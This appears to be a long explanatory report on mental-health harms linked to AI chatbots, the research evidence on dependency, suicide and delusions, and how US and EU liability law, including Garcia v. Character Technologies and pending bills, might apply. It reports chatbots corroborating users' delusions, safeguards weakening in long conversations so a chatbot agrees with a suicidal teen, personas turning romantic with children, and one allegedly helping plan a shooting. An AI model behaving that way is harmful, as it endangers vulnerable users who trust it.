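| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number, out of 800 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
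| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some people by mistake. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The estimates are also more than a year old.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People who are already planning suicide may tell a chatbot about it because it is available at night and doesn't judge them. According to Tech Policy Press, 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, so any product that most teenagers use will have many depressed users.

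The same problem affects deaths, as a rough calculation shows. Suicide kills 720,000 to 800,000 people a year worldwide (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*). If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the average rate for the world's 8.2 billion people, about 1,400 of them would die every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Its users aren't an average sample of humanity, so the true number could be quite different, but the number is still large enough that dozens of cases would probably come to light whether or not ChatGPT was dangerous. On the other hand, if ChatGPT raised the risk by only 1%, it would cause more than 700 extra deaths a year, which nobody could detect in national statistics. A 1% reduction would be equally hard to detect.

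OpenAI's figures on how its models respond are more useful for judging its conduct. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 update met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the model presumably fails less often in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the automated grading. The improvement suggests that the August version was less safe than it could have been, which plaintiffs will probably point out.

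### What children say about their own use

The best recent data on children's AI use comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% had used AI and 24% used it daily. Both figures include AI summaries in search results, so they overstate chatbot use. The survey found that 67% had used a chatbot.

Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. One in five AI users said a month without AI would be hard, rising to 42% among daily users. Among chatbot users, 17% had seen something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those children told a trusted adult. The survey answers aren't detailed enough to distinguish a crude joke from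 a sexual conversation.

Answers to such questions depend a lot on wording. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) reports that 12% of teenagers in a Pew survey said they had used AI for "emotional support". A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend might well say yes to Common Sense Media's question and no to Pew's.

The survey also found that 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media says that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or that relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, but studies that follow people over time can provide better evidence.

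### What happens when researchers follow users over time

The most informative experiment so far is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that acted anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups at the end are probably due to the version people used.

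The warmer versions made people more attached. Their users scored about 6 points higher than users of the colder versions on a 100-point scale of sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in the future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

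But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over the four weeks. The effect on social health was also close to zero. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference, even though participants noticed it. This is some evidence that memory doesn't cause dependence, at least in the first month.

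The trial included no teenagers, and the researchers monitored participants' welfare. They randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots, but assigned no one to go without a chatbot. An average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few people. At the world's average suicide rate, about one person in a group of 2,028 would die by suicide every five years, so a four-week trial of this size cannot show whether chatbots affect suicide deaths.

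Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use at follow-up, and people who were using chatbots heavily at that point saw less of other people in person and had lower wellbeing. This indirect link between early use and later wellbeing was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing a year later.

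The order of events is also unclear. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and then turned to chatbots. Almost 63% of the original participants had dropped out. The researchers adjusted for differences between those who stayed and those who left, but only for differences they had measured.

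*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people once and found that daily AI users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* followed 3,109 American adults and used statistical weighting to make frequent and infrequent users more comparable, as a randomized trial would. Frequent users ended up scoring 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 16% of the original participants returned for the follow-up, and both studies covered AI use of all kinds, so they provide little evidence about companion chatbots. Still, the contrast between their results suggests that at least part of the link in the first study comes from existing differences between heavy users and other people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use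 and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a consistent result in Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

Other research has found no effect or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some of its 183 participants to chat with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days and others to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

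Evidence on delusions is weaker, because researchers mostly have case reports and volunteers' transcripts. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, has collected almost 300 cases. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of those spirals. This is good evidence of a fault in the chatbots, but it can't show how common such spirals are or whether the chatbots started them. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that the existing cases can't prove causation. In one of those cases, described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot had contributed to the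 patient's deterioration but wasn't the primary cause.

Given these studies, ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to do large psychological harm to the average adult within a few weeks or months. But the lawsuits are mostly about unusual conversations with vulnerable people, many of them young, and researchers have barely studied such conversations. Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a text-message counseling service, found no study that followed young people to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide.

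### What would show that a chatbot made a death more likely

A saved conversation can prove that someone talked to a chatbot shortly before dying, but showing that the chatbot made the death more likely requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, or with a safer version. OpenAI contested this point in its answer to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither claim rules out causation, since a chatbot can endanger someone who was already at risk, and can give good advice one day and terrible advice the next.

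When a company introduces a new safeguard, it could test the effect on suicide attempts by first giving the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users. If fewer people in that half attempted suicide over the next few months, the older version was probably making attempts more likely. Because attempts are rare and deaths rarer still, such a study would need millions of users and, with their consent, some link to their medical records. Only the companies have enough users to run it, and none is publicly known to have done so.

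Without the companies' help, researchers could check whether suicides among teenagers rose faster in places where chatbots spread faster. They would have to account for the other differences between those places. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes a similar study of the crisis line that Americans can reach by calling or texting 988. Suicide deaths fell most in the states where use of the line grew most, although the hotline may not explain the whole decline. The national trend alone is little help in judging the effect of chatbots. Suicides among young adults have fallen since July 2022, a period that includes the whole history of ChatGPT, but this doesn't prove that ChatGPT saves lives.

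A third approach is to recruit teenagers who are already at risk, record their mental health before they begin using a chatbot heavily, and check on them every few weeks. This would show whether heavy use came before or after any decline in their mental health. It might also show that chatbots help some teenagers and harm others. Even a cautious response can hurt a user. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them.

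None of this would settle what happened to one person. The most useful evidence for that is the order of events in the conversation. The case for causation is stronger if the user showed no sign of a plan until the chatbot raised the idea, or was about to tell a parent and the chatbot talked them out of it. It is weaker if the user arrived with a plan and the chatbot repeatedly tried to change their mind. Experts can also give the same messages to a safer model and see how it responds, though they can't know whether a better answer would have saved the user. The Habib family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. That makes their account more plausible, but teenagers often hide their distress, so the messages will probably matter more.

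## Is a chatbot a product, a service or speech?

A family that can prove a chatbot contributed to a death still needs a legal claim that fits chatbots. If the chatbot is a product, the family can argue that its design was defective or that it needed a better warning, sometimes without proving that the company was careless. If the chatbot is a service, like tax advice or a haircut, the family will usually have to prove negligence. If the chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment may block either kind of claim, or limit it to things other than what the chatbot said.

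The labels can overlap. A cookbook whose staples cut a reader's hand is a defective product. But if one of its recipes makes the reader sick, most courts would say the complaint is about ideas, which aren't products. Chatbots are harder to classify because nearly everything they do takes the form of words.

### The arguments for each label

People who call a chatbot a product point out that a company designs one app and markets it to millions of people, so the usual reasons for strict liability seem to apply. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). At least one Florida court has already treated an app as a product. A person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The court did so because the alleged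 defect was in the app, not in any idea it expressed.

The argument for calling a chatbot a service is that product law developed around physical things. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, defines a product as "tangible personal property", though it adds things like electricity if people buy and use them in a similar enough way. A chatbot runs on the company's computers and answers each user differently, which makes it more like an adviser than a physical good. In May 2026, Google moved to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability (Mealey's, 2026). In October, OpenAI responded to three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The service argument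 is stronger against a complaint about one odd reply than against a complaint about a feature that every user gets.

Companies also argue that a chatbot's replies are speech because they communicate ideas. The National Constitution Center quotes Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, as saying that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The EFF, a digital rights group, adds that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of the people who built it and the people who use it. It warns that if the First Amendment didn't cover chatbots, the government could ban those that criticize the administration.

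That is a good reason to protect chatbots from censorship, but it doesn't rule out lawsuits over what chatbots write, since people can sue human speakers for wrongs such as defamation and fraud. In one of the Florida State suits, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

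### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The fullest ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI heavily, died by suicide. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

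Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and she alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

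Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't sell to. But she was "not prepared", "at this stage", to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but hadn't explained what the two had in common that deserved protection. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts those are.

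The negligence claim survived too, so the case would have continued even if Conway had called Character.AI a service. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person. Conway relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to show that releasing the app created such a risk.

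In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the ruling is wrong on almost every point. He thinks that words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking. He also argues that intangible things are never products, and that there is no real line between an app's defects and its ideas because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes Conway's treatment of speech.

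Goldman seems right that a chatbot's replies are speech in the ordinary sense, and an appeals court might well have agreed with him. His attack on the idea of a design defect is less convincing, because a court can describe a missing age check without quoting any messages. Goldman replied that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That reply became weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

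No appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE, a free speech group, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court can't automatically appeal right away. FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The January 2026 settlement then ended the case. A June order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), deals only with a law firm's claim to a share of the fees.

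One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another, so other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning or ignore it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as a sign that courts are extending to chatbots the focus on design they developed in social media cases. Later rulings have added little on this point. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which includes a strict liability claim, while related cases proceed in California's state courts. That ruling was about which court should hear the dispute and didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

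### Three cases that test the labels

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) involved a similar error in a book. Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. An AI company can cite *Winter*, but its own chatbot wrote the answer, whereas the publisher hadn't written the book. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools and which other courts had treated as products. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too. An app sold for identifying mushrooms could therefore be a product even if a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same answer was not.

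If a chatbot persona tells a child that it loves her, the message itself is content, so under Conway's approach it can't be the defect. Her parents would have to complain that the company built a persona that becomes romantic with anyone who encourages it, and then let children use it. Goldman's objection has some force here, because a safer persona would say different things. Calling the chatbot a service wouldn't avoid the problem, since the First Amendment can limit negligence claims too. The result would probably depend on how much protection a court gives to romantic talk that a company's software directs at a child.

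An app with no crisis safeguard is the easiest of these cases to fit into product law. The plaintiff can describe a safer design, such as the same app with a system that detects signs of suicidal intent, interrupts the conversation and offers a crisis line. The court doesn't have to judge any opinion the chatbot expressed. The company might object that requiring a crisis message would force it to speak, but courts have long allowed liability for failing to warn about a product's dangers. A negligence claim would also be fairly strong if the company did nothing despite knowing that its users talked about suicide.

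### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Companies may also have a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta. Under the key provision, quoted in Reason, a service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it, so the dispute is about who creates a chatbot's replies.

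A company seems to create its chatbot's replies, at least in part, because its model composes them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, thinks it doesn't cover chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media. An article in the Daily Journal compares chatbots with a roommate-matching site that lost its immunity because it made users disclose legally protected characteristics through a drop-down menu. If writing menu options can make a site partly responsible for what its users say, writing whole paragraphs surely can. No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to AI-generated text, according to the article.

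The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges text that other people supplied in its training data and the user's prompt, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page. It is also somewhat plausible on Character.AI, where users can name and describe characters for others to talk to, although Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The argument is hard to apply to a message that a companion chatbot composes for one teenager, because no other person wrote it.

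Courts have ruled on some related questions. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a 2024 decision that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, and two decisions suggesting that Meta might lose its immunity when its AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) says that the later Meta decision, from March 2026, could expose platforms to liability for advertising that their AI tools produce if other courts follow it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the immunity at the start of a case.

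Section 230 is also hard to combine with the free speech defense, because a company using Section 230 has to say that the chatbot's words came from someone else, while a company claiming a right to express itself through its chatbot has to say that the words are its own. Goldman points out that a company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on the listener's rights. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Character.AI didn't use Section 230 as a defense in the suits against it, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work.

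Section 230 doesn't necessarily protect the design of a service, even when other people wrote the posts on it. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that it didn't bar the state's claims that Instagram's features encourage compulsive use by children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Companies may also have to wait a long time to challenge such rulings. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's decision to deny it immunity. The company then has to keep litigating or settle, and a settlement leaves the law as unclear as it was after *Garcia*.

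### What a jury made of design claims

The closest thing so far to a jury trial of these claims was a social media case. A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube, saying that she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*). The jurors answered "yes" to every question about negligence and failure to warn, each time by 10 to 2, according to Good Morning America (2026). They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

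The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that Meta argued teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and that Google said YouTube isn't a social media site. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. An appeals court could still overturn it.

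The jury did not find that Instagram or YouTube was a defective product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California cases, had thrown out the product liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims continue. That same year, a federal judge handling similar suits against the same companies allowed some product claims. The verdict therefore suggests that people suing chatbot companies can win claims over design even if courts decide that a chatbot is a service.

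Lawyers in social media cases have to separate a platform's design from what other people post there, whereas a chatbot company is responsible for the design and, on the better reading of Section 230, for the words too. But a chatbot's replies look more like speech than a feed does. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on children's feeds and said that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A chatbot company could accept that reasoning and still argue that it doesn't apply to a chatbot's replies.

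A win for one injured user does not mean that everyone who bears a cost can sue. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### The European Union's answer

The EU has settled part of this dispute by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines "product" to include software. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or over the internet, and their developers count as manufacturers. A company therefore can't avoid the directive by calling its chatbot an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

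Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health, so a child's diagnosed depression could qualify but ordinary sadness would not.

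The directive also makes these cases easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. US plaintiffs can already demand a great deal of evidence from defendants, but in many European countries this is a bigger change. The court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows any of the following:

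- the company failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to produce;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that whichever it presumes is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They could matter a great deal in a chatbot case, where the claimant would otherwise have to explain how the model works internally.

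A bad answer to a factual question is still a difficult case even in Europe, because the directive's preamble also says that information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, although a reader had followed it and been injured. A chatbot company could argue that its model's answers are information too, and a claimant could reply that software is unsafe if it generates dangerous answers.

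The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for the 27 member states to write the rules into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. But a substantially modified product can count as a new one, so a major update may bring an older chatbot under the new directive.

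The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans who sue a business for using a chatbot carelessly, without claiming that the chatbot was defective, must still rely on national negligence law.

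## What an injured person must prove: negligence, defect and strict liability

Several American bills would classify chatbots as products by statute, as the EU has done. Depending on the bill, an injured user would still have to prove that the company was careless, that the chatbot was defective, or only that using it caused the injury. Other bills would instead protect companies that meet certain conditions.

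An invented case illustrates the differences. Lena is 15 and has talked to a chatbot most evenings for several months. One night she tells it she feels hopeless, and it suggests a crisis line. Four hours into the conversation, its safeguards have weakened, and it agrees with her that nothing will get better. She harms herself and survives with a serious injury. One company built the model and runs the app. Before launch, it tested how the chatbot answered single messages about self-harm and got good results, but it never tested a long conversation.

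### What Lena would have to prove today

In an ordinary negligence suit, Lena's parents, suing on her behalf, would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations, and that such testing would probably have prevented her injury. The gap in the testing is their best evidence of carelessness. The company would probably answer that its tests were as good as its competitors' and that Lena was already in danger. Her parents could also argue that the design was defective if the court treats chatbots as products, but they might first have to argue over whether the chatbot is one, as the plaintiff did in *Garcia*.

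Since January 1, 2026, a company sued in California can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm when it acted in a way it wasn't designed to, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The company can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### The AI LEAD Act

The federal bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley would give Lena a claim in federal court whether or not her state treats software as a product. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), offers four grounds, and she needs only one:

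- The company didn't take reasonable care in designing the chatbot.
- The company didn't take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The company made a specific promise about the chatbot, called an express warranty, and the chatbot didn't live up to it.
- The chatbot was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Whichever ground the injured person relies on, she must also show that the failure was more likely than not a proximate cause of her injury. Only the defect ground is a form of strict liability.

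To win a design defect claim, Lena must usually point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. A good example is the same chatbot with a check for signs of danger across the whole conversation. A claimant can skip this step if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define the term. The bill's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a claimant relying on the strict liability ground must prove a safer design too. If so, strict liability would make Lena's case only slightly easier, because she would be arguing about much the same tests and safeguards as in a negligence case.

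Two provisions of the bill could help Lena more. A company normally doesn't have to warn of an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The company therefore couldn't easily argue that everybody knows chatbots get worse in long conversations. The warranty ground could be even easier to prove. If the company's website promised that the chatbot always directs users in crisis to help, Lena would have to prove only that the company made this promise, that the chatbot didn't do what was promised, and that this failure caused the harm.

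A court could also infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one wasn't caused solely by something else. This rule helps someone whose toaster bursts into flames. It helps Lena much less, because teenagers harmed themselves long before chatbots existed, so self-harm isn't the kind of incident that ordinarily results from a product defect.

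The company's terms of service couldn't waive her rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This ban seems to cover the common clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. She would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The four years don't run while a person is under a legal disability. The Senate Judiciary Committee gives minors as an example, so she could probably sue until she turned 22.

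The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. Companies could fairly complain that they released their chatbots under a different standard. Courts usually presume that a new liability law covers only later conduct, but Congress can override that presumption with explicit language, which this bill contains.

The claimant doesn't have to be a user, so the heirs of someone killed by a user could also sue. If Lena's app came from a small company that had licensed the model, the court would normally dismiss the claim against that company once the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the small company would owe the same amount instead, though it could try to recover the money from the developer.

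The bill has an unusual mix of supporters. Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and several parents' groups among its endorsers. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists no recorded votes, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill still in committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would put similar rules into state law.

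### New Jersey's A5607

New Jersey's bill comes much closer to making the company pay whenever its chatbot causes an injury. A provider would have a duty to ensure that using its chatbot doesn't injure a user, and it could be liable even if it "exercised all reasonable care" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). So neither the company's good results on single messages nor a perfect set of tests on long conversations would be a defense to Lena's claim.

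*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Its drafters compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. Someone burned by a charger has to show that it was defective, but the bill makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot", without mentioning a defect. The next line makes chatbots products in product liability suits, so a judge might decide that a defect must still be proved. If not, an injured user has to prove only that they used the chatbot and that it caused their injury.

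The injured person would still have a lot to prove. The company would argue that she would have harmed herself anyway, and nothing in the clause helps her answer that. The EU's directive lets a court presume causation in some cases, but the New Jersey bill does not. Under strict liability, a family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but in self-harm cases carelessness may be easier to prove than causation.

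The clause is also limited to injuries to users. If a chatbot encouraged a man's paranoia and he attacked his mother, she would have to rely on existing law.

The bill has separate privacy and disclosure rules. According to the official statement reprinted in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), a user harmed by a violation of certain provisions can recover actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney fees. The attorney general can seek an injunction, and each violation carries a $5,000 civil penalty. In the model bill, this right to sue covers the privacy and disclosure rules, while physical injuries fall under the liability clause.

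One privacy rule could make injury cases harder to prove. New Jersey would generally bar companies from keeping a user's chat log for more than two years, while the model bill allows ten years. Lena's log is her main evidence. She could download it at any time, and the company could keep it longer if another law required it. But if a family took three years to suspect the chatbot, the log might already have been deleted.

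The Assembly's public safety committee approved A5607 on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one. Assemblyman Paul Kanitra abstained and compared the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire, and Assemblywoman Carol Murphy voted yes with reservations. Pizarro reports that members were also unsure of the bill's geographic reach. By mid-November the bill was in the Appropriations Committee, and it still needs votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

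Other states are considering similar rules. An April count by a citizens' group found 25 states considering liability for chatbot companies and three that had already enacted protections (Hanson, 2026, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) has nearly the same liability clause as the model bill and states directly that a harmed user can sue for damages.

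### When poor testing helps to prove a defect

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills, which have no force unless a state adopts them. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, still requires a defect but lists factors for courts to consider in deciding whether there was one. The factors fall into three groups: whether people could understand and stop what the AI model was doing, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and how the developer tested the model before release.

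The testing must be "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" for what the model can do and how people will foreseeably use it. A court would consider whether the developer:

- looked for the model's capacity to cause serious harm, including severe psychological harm;
- gave testers enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures;
- tested the model specifically for any high-risk field in which people would foreseeably use it;
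- checked the control mechanisms under realistic conditions as well as in the laboratory;
- kept its methods and results, and a record of any decision to release the model despite known risks;
- tested again after a material change.

The testing in Lena's case matters most under this bill. Teenagers foreseeably talk to chatbots for hours, so a test that stops after one message is too narrow in scope and can't show whether safeguards weaken over time. Her parents could use this gap to argue that the chatbot itself was defective, whereas under ordinary negligence it shows only that the company was careless. The company could reply that it tested as thoroughly as anyone in the industry, but meeting the state of the art wouldn't by itself defeat the claim if its testing fell short of the listed practices.

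Proving poor testing wouldn't be enough for Lena to win, because testing is one of several considerations and a badly tested chatbot could still be safe. She would also have to prove that the defect caused her injury.

The developer must keep its test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for at least six years after release. If it can't produce the relevant records, the court may assume that they would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference"). Suppose Lena's company says that it tested some long conversations but deleted the results. A judge could assume that the results were bad. If the company never ran such tests, the judge could see from its other records how little it tested. A company would therefore gain less by skipping tests to avoid creating evidence.

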